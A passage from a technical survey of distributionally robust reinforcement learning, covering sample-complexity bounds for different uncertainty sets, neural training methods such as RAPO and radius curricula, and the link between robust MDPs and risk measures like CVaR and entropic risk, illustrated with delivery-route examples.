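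Chi-square sets magnify errors in the probabilities of rare events. With two outcomes, the adversary can raise the probability of the bad one from p̂ to p̂ + √(σp̂(1 − p̂)). At σ = 1, an estimate of 0.01 gives a worst case of 0.11, while an estimate of 0.02 gives 0.16. An error of 0.01 in the estimate therefore becomes an error of 0.05 in the worst case, whereas under total variation it would stay at 0.01. Around p̂ = 0.01, errors grow about sixfold, so the planner needs about 35 times as many samples as under total variation to estimate the worst-case probability equally well.

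KL sets have the same weakness. The early upper bounds that Wang and colleagues list contain a factor of exp(1/(1 − γ)), or about 10⁴³ for γ = 0.99. Later bounds replaced it with powers of 1/p, where p is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. For radii up to 1, Wang and colleagues reduce the requirement to the ordinary one multiplied by

min(exp(2σ/p), 1 + 2√σ/p, 2/p) + √σ/(1 − γ)

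For radii between 1 and log(1/p), the multiplier is 1/p + e^σ/(1 − γ). They also prove that, for radii from 1 − γ up to log(1/p), no algorithm can do better than the ordinary requirement multiplied by

max(1, σe^σ/(1 − γ), σ²(1 − γ)/p)

The robust problem needs no more data than the ordinary one when the radius σ is below both (1 − γ)² and p. With γ = 0.99, σ must be below 0.0001, so a probability of 0.1 can rise only to about 0.104.

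The comparison is more useful if each set's radius is chosen to let the delivery firm's blockage probability double from 0.1 to 0.2. The table assumes that γ = 0.99 and that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.1.

| Set | Radius | Data needed, as a multiple of the ordinary requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| KL | 0.044 | Between 5 and 23 |
| Chi-square | 0.111 | Between 7 and 111 |

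The KL bounds are further apart when some transitions are very rare. With γ = 0.99, σ = 0.01 and p = 0.0001, they differ by a factor of about 1,000. The introduction of the KL paper gives 100 as the largest possible gap for these values of γ and p, but the paper's detailed results contradict this.

Once the radius reaches log(1/p), the problem becomes the worst-path search described earlier, and the requirement drops to about SA/p regardless of ε. Samples are needed only to identify which transitions are possible. If the rarest transition has probability 0.01, 688 draws give a 99.9% chance of seeing it at least once. The requirement is low because the policy uses almost none of the information in the data, so it is not a reason to choose such a large radius.

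All these bounds are for methods that estimate a transition model first. Methods that learn values directly from samples don't have to store a model, but they have weaker guarantees. The best KL bounds that Wang and colleagues list for these methods are SA/(p(1 − γ)⁵ε²) and SA/(p³(1 − γ)⁴ε²).

### Linked actions

An s-rectangular set may require a randomised policy, and there are far more randomised policies than deterministic ones. Earlier analyses had to control the estimation error over all of them, and their bounds grew with S²A² or faster. Li, Wang and Si (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove an upper bound of

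SA / (p(1 − γ)⁴ε²)

for KL sets and for a family of divergences that includes chi-square. It holds for every positive radius and allows rewards to depend on the next state. The paper's abstract omits the factor 1/p, which can be large.

Li and colleagues also give explicit constants, which show how far such guarantees are from practical sample sizes. They ran their method on an inventory problem with 16 stock levels, six possible order sizes, γ = 0.9 and a smallest demand probability of 0.1. For this problem, with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees a policy within 1 of the best robust value, on a scale from 0 to 10, with 95% confidence, given about 380 million samples per state-action pair. In the experiment, the error shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples per pair, which confirms the predicted rate but doesn't test the constant.

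The inventory example was also meant to show why linking the actions is realistic. Demand doesn't depend on how much the shop orders, so an adversary shouldn't be able to pair large orders with low demand and small orders with high demand. But the set in the theorems only limits the total divergence over all actions, so the adversary can still choose a different demand distribution for each order size within that limit.

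### Offline data and two layers of pessimism

An offline dataset may contain some state-action pairs thousands of times and others hardly ever. Shi and colleagues show that if every pair makes up at least a share μ of the data, 1/μ in effect replaces SA, the number of pairs, in their bounds. With 40 pairs sampled equally, μ is 1/40 and the bound stays the same. If the rarest of the 40 makes up one record in 10,000, the bound is 250 times as large.

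Real datasets often have no records of some state-action pairs, which makes μ zero. The planner then needs separate allowances for changes in the environment and for missing data. Suppose the delivery firm has driven a new route once and found it clear, so the estimated probability of a blockage is 0. The route is worth 10 when clear and 0 when blocked, and the alternative is always worth 8. A total variation radius of 0.1 lowers the new route's value to 9. The robust planner still chooses the new route after one trip, because the radius allows for changes in traffic but doesn't account for the number of trips.

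The allowance for scarce data does depend on that number. After one clear trip, an exact 95% interval for the blockage probability extends up to 0.975. Adding 0.1 for shift raises the upper limit to 1, so the new route is worth 0 in the worst case. The two layers give the following results for the original fast route.

| Records | Highest blockage probability given the data | After adding 0.1 for shift | Worst value |
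|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blockages in 20 trips | 0.32 | 0.42 | 5.8 |
| 10 blockages in 100 trips | 0.18 | 0.28 | 7.2 |
| Unlimited, with a true rate of 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8.0 |

A robust policy has to allow for both scarce data and a shift in the transition model after training, and more data removes only the first need. Jose Blanchet and coauthors call this combination double pessimism. Their algorithm takes every nominal model consistent with the data, puts an uncertainty set around each, and picks the policy with the best worst-case result across all the sets. Other methods subtract from each estimated value a penalty that shrinks as the number of records grows.

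With total variation, the two layers amount to a single set whose radius, chosen separately for each state-action pair, is the sum of their radii. Keeping the layers separate matters more with KL, because a KL set around the raw estimate cannot include an outcome missing from the records. Some nominal models consistent with the data may allow that outcome, and the KL sets around those models then include it too.

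Double pessimism also works without data on every state and action. The data need to cover only those that the best robust policy would encounter under any kernel in the uncertainty set, including the worst one. This can still be hard to satisfy. If a firm's drivers have never left the main roads, it has no data on the detours they would need if those roads closed. For total variation sets and tasks of H steps, the bound is CH⁴S²A/ε², where C measures how poorly the data cover the required states and actions.

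### Online learning and the states that training never shows

An agent learning online can't choose which state to sample, and this can make the robust problem impossible to learn. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* with a two-state, two-action example. Each episode lasts three steps and starts in a good state, where the reward is 1 per step. In the other, bad state, the reward is 0. Under the nominal kernel, the agent always stays in the good state. In the bad state, one action returns to the good state with high probability and the other with low probability, but the agent doesn't know which.

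Let those probabilities be 0.9 and 0.1, and let the total variation radius be 0.1. The adversary can push the agent into the bad state with probability 0.1, so the best robust policy must take the right action there. Taking the wrong one lowers the robust value by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.08. Training never visits the bad state, so more episodes don't help the agent learn which action is right. The best it can do there is choose between the two actions with equal probability, which loses 0.04 compared with the best robust policy. A planner with simulator access could learn the right action by sampling both in the bad state.

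A robot trained in a simulator where it never falls over would have no opportunity to learn how to get up, and a robust policy for a slippery floor depends on that skill.

Making the bad state merely rare doesn't help much. If the agent reaches it with probability 2⁻ᴴ in a task of H steps, it would see the state about once in a billion attempts when H = 30. Lu and colleagues also point out that a proof in a 2022 paper by Dong and coauthors misuses one of its lemmas. That paper had claimed that efficient learning is possible as long as the nominal kernel can reach every state.

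To make learning possible, Lu and colleagues assume that the lowest robust value of any state is 0. The adversary then sends the agent to a state where no action can earn a guaranteed reward, so the agent doesn't need to know how to act there. The assumption holds if there is a fail state, such as a broken-down robot, that gives no reward and that the process can't leave.

Under this assumption, the worst case over a total variation set equals (1 − σ) times the worst case over a second set, in which no probability may exceed 1/(1 − σ) times its nominal value. The parcel example from the section on shapes satisfies the assumption because a lost parcel is worth 0. In that example, a radius of 0.1 lowered the mean to 6.3, which equals 0.9 times 7.0, the worst mean over the second set. Every outcome in the second set is possible under the nominal kernel, so it can appear during training.

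The algorithm repeats the following steps in each episode:

1. Estimate the nominal kernel from all the transitions so far.
2. Solve the robust Bellman equation for the estimated kernel, adding a bonus to actions the agent has rarely tried.
3. Follow the resulting policy for one episode and record what happens.

It is therefore pessimistic about the adversary but optimistic about whatever it hasn't yet explored. At the end, it returns one of its past policies at random. It needs about

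min(H, 1/σ) · H²SA / ε²

episodes of H steps each. A larger radius reduces the requirement, for the same reason as with simulator access.

The assumption is natural in some problems. Lu and colleagues apply the method to an inventory model in which too large a backlog triggers a permanent emergency state. In other problems, adding an artificial fail state changes the task. It does no harm in an ordinary problem, because the process never goes there, but in a robust problem the adversary would use it. In the two-state example, the adversary would send the agent to the fail state instead of the bad state, and the agent would no longer have any reason to learn how to recover.

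### Large state spaces

Bounds that grow with the number of states are useless when the states are camera images. Function approximation replaces the table of values with a family of functions, and researchers aim for bounds that depend on the complexity of that family instead of the number of states.

The linear case builds on the d-rectangular sets introduced earlier, in which every row of the kernel is a weighted average of d factors with known weights u_i(s, a). If the reward is a weighted sum of the same kind, with coefficients r_i, the robust value of taking action a in state s is

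Σ u_i(s, a) · [ r_i + γ · min over w_i of Σ w_i(s′)V(s′) ]

The part in brackets doesn't depend on s or a, so each update requires only d numbers, however many states there are.

This fails if the planner instead puts a separate uncertainty set around each row. Suppose one factor always leads to a state worth 10 and the other to a state worth 0. A row that uses only one factor is deterministic, so a chi-square adversary can't change it, and its worst-case value is 10 or 0. A row that mixes the two equally has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, and a radius of 0.04 lowers its value to 5 − √0.04 × 5 = 4. A linear function that fits the two single-factor rows would give the mixed row a value of 5. Linear methods therefore usually put the uncertainty on the factors.

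Most of this work still needs assumptions about coverage. Offline methods need records that contain information about each factor. Lu and colleagues cite an online method by Liu and Xu that learns efficiently with linear features if there is a fail state.

With neural networks or other general function classes, the minimisation becomes a learning problem. The dual formula for total variation needs the best cap α for every state-action pair, and a planner can't solve for each one separately when there are too many pairs. Panaganti and coauthors train a second function on offline data to predict the cap. The formula also contains the lowest value over all states, which would require searching the whole state space. Panaganti and coauthors avoid this search by assuming a fail state, which makes the lowest value 0 and removes the term.

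Guarantees of this kind usually assume that the function class can closely represent the result of a robust update, which is hard to check for a neural network. The bound that Lu and colleagues list for Panaganti's method also grows without limit, as 1/σ², when the radius σ approaches 0, even though the problem then becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. This growth is a weakness of the analysis and is little evidence that small radii require more data. For online learning with general function classes, Ghosh, Atia and Wang rely on the common-support assumption described earlier.

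### The main bounds

In the table, p is the smallest positive transition probability, μ is the smallest share of the data that any pair receives, and C and C′ measure how poorly the data cover the required situations. "Matching" means the upper and lower bounds agree apart from constants and logarithms.

| Setting | Set | Samples needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | None (ordinary learning) | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²), matching | Deployment follows the nominal kernel |
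| Simulator | Total variation | SA/((1 − γ)² max(1 − γ, σ)ε²), matching | The adversary can reach the worst state from anywhere |
| Simulator | Chi-square | At most SA(1 + σ)/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), matching for σ near 1 | Every possible outcome has positive nominal probability |
| Simulator | KL, σ between 1 and log(1/p) | At most SA(1/p + e^σ/(1 − γ))/((1 − γ)³ε²) | As for chi-square |
| Simulator | KL, σ at least log(1/p) | SA/p, matching | As for chi-square |
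| Simulator | s-rectangular KL or chi-square | At most SA/(p(1 − γ)⁴ε²) | As for chi-square, with one budget per state |
| Offline | Total variation | At most 1/(μ(1 − γ)² max(1 − γ, σ)ε²) | The data include every state-action pair |
| Offline | Total variation | At most CH⁴S²A/ε² | The data cover the best robust policy under every kernel in the set |
| Offline, general functions | Total variation | At most C′SA/((1 − γ)⁴σ²ε²) in the tabular case | A fail state and full coverage |
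| Online | Total variation | No number is enough in general | None |
| Online | Total variation | At most min(H, 1/σ)H²SA/ε² episodes | The lowest robust value is 0 |

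## Training robust policies with neural networks

For each state and action, an exact robust update searches the plausible probability distributions over next states for the worst one. But when a neural network learns to control a walking robot, each training step supplies only one state, one action and the next state that followed.

Ordinary Q-learning can learn from single sampled transitions. It estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and each transition moves the estimate towards the target r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′). The target computed from one next state is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the average target over possible next states, so the errors tend to cancel over many updates.

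The adversary's minimum depends on the whole row, so it cannot be computed from one sampled next state. Using a single sample as the estimate of the row gives that next state a probability of 1. A KL set around this estimate contains no other row, so the robust update reduces to the ordinary one at any radius. A total variation update moves σ of the probability to the worst state, but averaging this update over many samples gives the contamination value. In the parcel example with a radius of 0.1, this is 6.5 instead of the correct 6.3.

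More samples don't always help, because many physics simulators are deterministic. The same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, so a KL set around the simulator contains only the simulator's own transition model. A developer has to add some randomness to the simulator for the set to include other models.

### Learning the dual variable

For total variation, the dual formula offers a way out. If there is a fail state worth 0, the worst-case value of the next state is

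max over α of { average of min(V(s′), α) − σα }

For a fixed cap α, this is a plain average, so one next state estimates it without bias. Robust fitted Q-iteration, the offline method by Panaganti and coauthors mentioned earlier, uses this to train the second network, g(s, a), that predicts the caps:

1. Take a batch of recorded transitions and the current value estimates V.
2. Adjust g to raise the average of min(V(s′), g(s, a)) − σ · g(s, a).
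3. Fit Q(s, a) to the targets r + γ[min(V(s′), g(s, a)) − σ · g(s, a)], and repeat.

A small increase in g raises the first term in step 2 only when V(s′) is above g, but it always subtracts σ times that increase. The best g is therefore the level that separates the top share σ of next states from the rest. For the parcels with σ = 0.1, that level is 9, the same cap found by sorting.

Errors in g make the policy more cautious, because the formula takes a maximum over caps and a wrong cap can only lower the result. For the parcels, a cap of 8 would give 5.8 instead of 6.3. Errors in the value network can raise or lower the estimate, so the final estimate is a lower bound only if that network is accurate.

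The KL formula takes the logarithm of an average over next states. Estimating this logarithm from a single next state gives a biased result, so KL methods need several next states for each state and action.

### Q-learning with contamination

A contamination set needs no dual variable. In *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee and Tsukamoto (2026) use an update that Yue Wang and Shaofeng Zou introduced in 2021:

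Q(s, a) ← (1 − c) · Q(s, a) + c · [ r + γ(1 − ρ)V(s′) + γρ · min V ]

Here c is the step size and V(s) is the highest Q-value in state s. The estimates come close to the true robust values with high probability if they are stored in a table, the steps are small and the data keep visiting every state-action pair. In large problems, finding the lowest value over all states is again an obstacle.

The bigger problem is that a developer could get the same policy from ordinary Q-learning by lowering the discount factor to γ(1 − ρ). Banerjee and Tsukamoto let rewards depend only on the current state and action and use the same ρ everywhere, so contamination only shortens the planning horizon, as the section on shapes explained. They also fine-tune a language model to predict the initial table from a text description of the task, which speeds up learning but leads to the same policy.

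### Robust policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods change a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its value fastest. In the robust setting, changing the policy can also change which kernel is worst. If only one kernel is worst for the current policy, however, the robust value initially changes at the same rate as if that kernel were fixed. An algorithm can therefore find the worst kernel, hold it fixed and take an ordinary gradient step. According to Hafsi and colleagues, a 2023 method that alternates these two steps is guaranteed to reach the global optimum in discounted problems small enough to represent in a table.

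The rule fails when several kernels are equally bad. In the flood example, a driver who takes the left road with probability x has a worst-case probability of getting through of min(x, 1 − x). The slope is 1 below x = 0.5 and −1 above it, so gradient steps of a fixed size keep overshooting the best policy, x = 0.5. Ties like this are common at a robust optimum because the policy often balances two dangers.

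Hafsi and colleagues handle ties between worst-case kernels exactly for Wasserstein sets in small problems. Their algorithm lists every kernel that is within a small tolerance of being the worst, then looks for a change to the policy that improves its value under all of them. If there is none, it reduces the tolerance. They prove that the robust value never falls and that the algorithm approaches policies that no small change can improve, though these may not be the best overall. The list can be very long, since two candidates for each of 40 state-action pairs give about a trillion kernels. Their neural-network version assumes that ties don't affect the gradient, and it has no convergence proof.

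They tested the method on a version of the coin game from the section on caution, in which the agent can also decline to bet and loses a dollar on a tie. The ordinary policy bets unless the last toss showed exactly five heads. With a Wasserstein radius of 0.5 heads, the learned policy bets only after two or fewer heads or eight or more, and with a radius of 2 it never bets. The expected profits below, in dollars per round, follow from the published policies if all ten coins have the same bias.

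| Policy | Heads 50% of the time (nominal) | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.35 | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| Radius 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Radius 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Radius 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the model is right, a radius of half a head reduces profit by more than 70%. A bias of 60% raises the expected number of heads by one, twice that radius, yet the ordinary policy still earns more than the robust one. The robust policy earns less because it guards against an adversary that can choose a different distribution after every toss, always against the current bet, whereas a biased coin keeps the same bias.

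### Trained opponents

In 2017, Lerrel Pinto and coauthors introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in which a second network replaces the minimisation. The first network controls the robot, while the second applies forces to it and receives the negative of the first network's reward. The uncertainty set consists of the transition models those forces can produce, and the limit on their strength serves as the radius. This set represents gusts and collisions better than it represents an incorrect friction coefficient.

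Action-robust reinforcement learning, which Chen Tessler and coauthors proposed in 2019, lets the opponent interfere with the robot's actions. In one version, the opponent chooses the action with probability ρ, so the value of a state is

V(s) = (1 − ρ) · max over a of Q(s, a) + ρ · min over a of Q(s, a)

This resembles contamination, except that the opponent can only send the robot to states that one of the robot's own actions could reach. This restriction makes the policy avoid particular dangers instead of only planning over a shorter horizon. Suppose a path along a cliff is worth 10 with the best action and 0 with the worst, while a path further inland is worth 9.5 with the best and 9 with the worst. With ρ = 0.1, the cliff path is worth 9 and the inland path 9.45, so the robot takes the inland path.

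If optimisation were exact, both methods would give a robust guarantee for their own sets. But a trained opponent may miss the most damaging disturbance, so the robot's score against it can be higher than the true worst case. A badly learned dual variable causes the opposite error, making the estimate too low.

Training two networks against each other can also be unstable. Suppose the driver and the flood in the two-road example both start close to the best strategy, which is to choose each road half the time. If each repeatedly takes a small gradient step against the other's current strategy, their strategies circle the best one and slowly move away from it. With steps of 0.05 and a starting distance of 0.01, the driver swings between almost always taking one road and almost always taking the other after about 800 steps. If the driver instead works out the worst flood before every step,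 its strategy stays within about 0.05 of the best one. Solving the adversary's problem more fully makes training steadier, but each step takes more computation.

### Training on many simulators

In domain randomisation, the developer varies physical parameters such as mass and friction between training episodes, without an adversary, and trains the policy to maximise its average return. EPOpt, which Aravind Rajeswaran and coauthors proposed in 2016, instead updates the policy using only the worst fraction of the simulated episodes. In the earlier example with ten equally likely blockage rates, the fast route's value averages 8.6 over all ten and 6.9 over the worst two.

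Both methods keep the physical parameters fixed throughout an episode, so a robot never faces high friction on the ramp and low friction on the ledge. This is often more realistic than a rectangular set, but neither method guarantees a minimum return, even over the simulators used for training. EPOpt can also treat a model as bad when its low return was due to chance. If it ran only one trip for each blockage rate, the worst tenth would contain only blocked trips, most of which could come from moderate rates.

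Daniel Mankowitz and coauthors took a more adversarial approach in their 2019 study of continuous control. They used a short list of simulators with different parameters and calculated each update from the simulator whose next state had the lowest value. In effect, an adversary can switch simulators at every step. Their robust policies outperformed ordinary ones under changed physics in nine simulated control tasks. The method needs simulators that can start from any state, and it does not protect the policy against models missing from the list.

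### Adversarial policy optimisation

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, combine a set of simulators with a KL adversary. Their method, RAPO, builds on PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. The nominal model is a mixture of simulators with different physical parameters, which provides the randomness that a single deterministic simulator lacks. RAPO applies pressure at two levels:

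- **Between simulators.** RAPO scores each simulator by the average value of the next states it produces and gives low-scoring simulators more weight, within a KL limit. With two equally weighted simulators and a limit of 0.1, the worse one would get a weight of 0.72. The score looks only one step ahead, so it may miss harm that builds up slowly.
- **Within each step.** RAPO draws several next states from the mixture and gives more weight to those with low values, again within a KL limit. A network predicts λ, the dual variable that controls how strongly the weights tilt.

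The description of that network is inconsistent. The printed loss trains it to lower the training target, but the dual formula uses the λ that gives the highest value. The pseudocode then corrects each prediction by bisection, the kind of search the network is supposed to replace. Replacing the network with a search made the policies less robust, which Kim and Sreenath attribute to the search's limited number of steps.

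The first RAPO experiments used Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, with five training runs per setting. They varied mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal value, with 0.8 to 1.2 as the training range. RAPO performed about as well as PPO inside that range and better than the other methods outside it. PPO's performance collapsed, domain randomisation declined more slowly, robust adversarial training was unstable and EPOpt was overly cautious.

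In a second test, a simulated drone had to move a load hanging from a cable along a set path. The load weighed up to 0.25 kg in the familiar conditions and 0.5 kg in the unfamiliar ones, where the cable was also longer and the disturbances could be twice as strong.

| Method | Tracking error, familiar (cm) | Tracking error, unfamiliar (cm) | Crashes, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
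| PPO with domain randomisation | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| Robust adversarial training | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

The tracking errors exclude crashed flights, which makes the methods that crashed most look more accurate. Domain randomisation accounts for most of the reduction in crashes, and RAPO for most of the improvement in accuracy. According to the paper, the crash rates come from 20 episodes, but 12% and 16% of 20 are not whole numbers. If there were 20 episodes, RAPO's true crash rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

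RAPO's results outside the training range are encouraging, but its theory does not explain them. Kim and Sreenath argue that the dual formula protects against more than the sampled simulators. But a KL adversary can only reweight next states that the nominal mixture produces, so simulators inside the training range may not cover conditions outside it. Any success there depends on how well the network generalises.

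### Raising the radius during training

A large radius can make early training so difficult that the policy never learns the basic task. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, therefore start with a small KL radius and raise it gradually. As the radius grows, the robust value falls at a rate of γ/(1 − γ) times the average dual variable, so their rule moves the radius towards a target more slowly when the dual variable is large.

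The radius can settle below the target. With γ = 0.99, an average dual variable of 0.01 and a pull of strength 1 towards the target, it would stop about 0.5 short. The experiments used a target of 1, which is extreme for a single step because a 10% risk could rise to about 69% each time.

Satheesh and colleagues trained policies for four simulated robots, using five runs of a million steps each. They added the curriculum to three standard algorithms, PPO, DDPG and SAC. The test conditions included random actions, sensor noise and altered physics. The table gives average returns when the physical parameters could vary by up to 50%.

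| Robot | PPO: ordinary | PPO: fixed radius | PPO: curriculum | SAC: ordinary | SAC: fixed radius | SAC: curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 386 | 478 | 935 | 2,192 | 2,193 | 2,642 |
| Walker2d | 611 | 293 | 636 | 849 | 805 | 1,662 |
| Humanoid | 127 | 128 | 215 | 130 | 124 | 240 |
| Hopper | 416 | 267 | 474 | 502 | 459 | 596 |

The curriculum gave the best or second-best result in 154 of the 180 combinations of robot, algorithm and test condition. Training with a fixed radius of 1 often did worse than ordinary training. With PPO, it scored lower in all 30 test conditions for Walker2d and Hopper.

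The gains probably do not come from robustness to a KL set. The simulator is deterministic, and the algorithm records only one next state for each transition. With radius δ and dual variable λ, the dual formula then reduces to V(s′) − λδ, which is highest when λ is 0. Solving the dual exactly would therefore give ordinary training at any radius. The measured differences must come from the network's approximation of λ, or from some other effect of the altered targets on learning.

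The choice of algorithm mattered at least as much as the curriculum. On three of the four robots, ordinary SAC scored higher than PPO with the curriculum. SAC rewards randomness in the policy, which may provide some robustness. The Humanoid scores are low for every method. The standard version of that task gives about 5 points for each step the robot stays upright, so an average return of 240 suggests that the robot usually fell within about 50 steps.

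### Do robust methods beat well-tuned ordinary ones?

Both experiments favour the new method, but neither shows that robust training beats an ordinary method tuned with equal care. Kim and Sreenath gave all the methods the same rollout budget and network size, although RAPO needed more computation per step. The best settings can still differ between methods, and domain randomisation in particular depends heavily on the range of parameters used in training. Widening that range is the obvious way to prepare for a heavier load.

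The baseline that Satheesh and colleagues call domain randomisation varies the KL radius at random and leaves the physics unchanged. They did not include domain randomisation in the usual sense. The natural baseline for each test would have been a policy trained under the same kind of disturbance, either altered physics or random actions.

The two papers also differ in how closely their tests match their training. RAPO's Walker2d tests extend the range of four parameters that its developers had already identified as important, so they don't show how the robot would cope with an unmodelled problem, such as a motor delay. The curriculum's tests are less like its training, but they don't measure its stated guarantee. Sensor noise changes what the robot observes, not the transition kernel, so a robust MDP of this kind does not cover it.

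Kim and Sreenath designed their own disruptions, as did Satheesh and colleagues, so their scores are not directly comparable. Shared benchmarks would make results easier to compare. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) provides more than 60 base tasks in robotics and control, to which researchers can add disruptions of different types and frequencies. For a fair comparison, researchers would tune every method, including domain randomisation, on one group of disruptions, such as changes in mass and friction, and test it on another, such as motor delays and worn joints.

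## The link to risk-averse objectives

A policy can produce bad results even when its model is exactly right. If a delivery firm knows that accidents block the fast route on 10% of trips, about one trip in ten on that route still ends with value 0. This variation is due to chance within a known model, whereas a firm that doesn't know whether the blockage probability is 0.1 or 0.2 is uncertain about the model itself. A robust MDP addresses uncertainty about the model by comparing each route's mean value under different models, without accounting for how far single trips fall from the mean. A risk-averse objective keeps one model and gives extra weight to the bad outcomes under it.

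Repeating the trip reduces the effect of chance on the average value per trip, but not the effect of uncertainty about q. If q is known to be 0.1, the average has a standard deviation of 3 for one trip and 0.03 for 10,000. If q is fixed at either 0.05 or 0.15 and the firm can't tell which, the average over many trips settles near 9.5 or 8.5, and more trips don't narrow that gap.

The mathematics of the two problems nevertheless coincides to a large extent, so an algorithm for one can often solve the other.

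### Why a risk measure is a worst case

A risk measure turns a random value into a single score, with higher scores better here. In 1999 Philippe Artzner and coauthors proposed four conditions for a sensible measure, which they called coherent:

- **Monotonicity.** If one option is at least as good as another in every outcome, its score is at least as high.
- **Translation.** Adding a certain amount c to every outcome adds c to the score.
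- **Scaling.** Doubling every outcome doubles the score.
- **Diversification.** The score of two options held together is at least the sum of their separate scores.

With finitely many outcomes, every coherent measure equals the lowest expected value over some set of probability distributions. Shapiro derives this from convex analysis in *Rectangular sets of probability measures*. Scaling and diversification make the score a concave function equal to the minimum of a collection of weighted sums of the outcomes. Monotonicity rules out negative weights, because improving an outcome with a negative weight could lower the score. Translation forces the weights to add up to 1, so they are probabilities and each weighted sum is an expected value. Conversely, the lowest expected value over any set of distributions satisfies all four conditions.

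The mean minus one standard deviation is a popular score that fails the test. It gives a free ticket with a 1% chance of winning 10 a score of 0.1 − 0.995, or about −0.9, while having no ticket scores 0. Winning has a negative weight when this score is written as a weighted sum. The uncapped formula for chi-square sets has the same defect at large radii.

### CVaR and entropic risk for the fast route

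CVaR at level α is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Here it applies to outcomes under one model, whereas the soft-robust objective in the section on caution applied it to models. The matching adversary may choose any distribution that gives no outcome more than 1/α times its nominal probability. As with the probability intervals in the section on shapes, it assigns as much probability as it can to the worst outcomes first. The outcomes it uses have nominal probabilities that add up to α, and each gets 1/α times its nominal probability, so the mean under the chosen distribution equals the CVaR.

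The fast route is worth 0 if it is blocked, which happens with probability 0.1, and 10 otherwise. For any α of at least 0.1, the adversary raises the blockage probability to 0.1/α, so the score is 10(1 − 0.1/α). At α = 0.5, the blockage probability doubles to 0.2 and the score falls to 8, the value of the safe route.

The entropic risk measure of a random value V is

−(1/β) · ln E[exp(−βV)]

where β > 0 sets the degree of caution. It equals the minimum, over all distributions p, of

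E_p[V] + (1/β) · KL(p, p̂)

so the adversary may choose any distribution that the nominal one p̂ doesn't rule out, but pays for its distance from p̂. To derive this, let p* be the distribution proportional to p̂ · exp(−βV). Substituting p* into the definition of the KL divergence gives, for every p,

E_p[V] + (1/β) · KL(p, p̂) = −(1/β) · ln E[exp(−βV)] + (1/β) · KL(p, p*)

The last term is never negative and is zero only when p = p*. The minimum is therefore the entropic risk, and p* attains it.

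With β = 0.151, the fast route's entropic risk is also 8, but its adversary is much harsher. It raises the blockage probability to about one third, which lowers the mean to 6.65, and adding the penalty of 1.35 gives 8. The table also includes the entropic value at risk (EVaR), the worst case over a KL set of radius −ln α.

| Measure | Setting that brings the fast route to 8 | Blockage probability chosen | Mean under it | Penalty |
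|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | α = 0.5 | 0.20 | 8 | None |
| EVaR | α = 0.957 | 0.20 | 8 | None |
| Entropic risk | β = 0.151 | 0.33 | 6.65 | 1.35 |

A risk level means little without the name of the measure. At α = 0.5, EVaR would value the fast route at only 4.2.

### Applying the measure at every step

In a multi-step problem, the risk measure can apply to each step's outcome or once to the total return. In the step-by-step version, a state's value is the highest risk-adjusted score of r + γV(s′) over the available actions, with s′ drawn from the nominal transition row. If the risk measure is coherent, duality makes each score the minimum expected value over a set of rows, and each state-action pair has its own set. The problem is therefore an sa-rectangular robust MDP with the usual robust Bellman equation, a result Li and Shapiro derive for finite horizons. For CVaR, each set contains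 the rows whose probabilities are at most 1/α times the nominal ones.

Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and Risk-Sensitivity in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that minimising a risk measure composed step by step from certain coherent ones is equivalent to solving a robust MDP. He also showed that minimising the expected exponential of the total cost is equivalent to solving a robust MDP with a KL penalty, which extends the entropic formula from a single decision to a whole process.

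Step-by-step scores can depend on when information arrives, even if the probabilities of the final results stay the same. Suppose a parcel passes through two depots, each of which independently delays it with probability 0.5. It is worth 0 if both depots delay it and 10 otherwise. If the firm learns only the final result, that result is 0 with probability 0.25, so CVaR at level 0.5, the average over the worst half of outcomes, is 5. Now suppose the firm also learns what happened at the first depot before the parcel reaches the second. After one delay, the worst half of outcomes is a second delay, so the score at that point is 0. Before the first depot, there is a 0.5 probability of reaching that score, so the worst half of outcomes again gives an overall score of 0.

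Applying CVaR once to the total return gives 5 in both cases, but it can lead a planner to abandon its plan. Suppose that after a first delay the firm can hand the parcel to a courier for a guaranteed value of 3. At the start, a plan to use the courier after a delay scores 3 and a plan to carry on scores 5, so the firm plans to carry on. If the first depot then delays the parcel and the firm recalculates CVaR at level 0.5, carrying on scores 0 and using the courier scores 3, so the firm switches to the courier.

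The entropic measure avoids both problems when there is no discounting, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the calculation can be split at any point. Grand-Clément reports that, under fairly general assumptions, it is the only measure that depends solely on the distribution of the return and can be computed step by step. Its limits, the plain expectation and the worst possible outcome, are the only coherent measures with this property.

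### How the two versions differ in caution

Over many independent steps, step-by-step CVaR is often much more cautious than CVaR of the whole return. With α = 0.4 and no discounting, a single fast trip scores 7.5, so a step-by-step planner always takes the safe route, and it would score ten fast trips at 75. The CVaR of the total from ten fast trips is 81.3, more than the 80 from ten safe trips, because clear roads on some trips usually offset blockages on others. For 100 fast trips, the step-by-step score is 750 and the whole-return score is about 870. The step-by-step adversary raises the blockage probability on every trip, much as a rectangular set lets all errors coincide.

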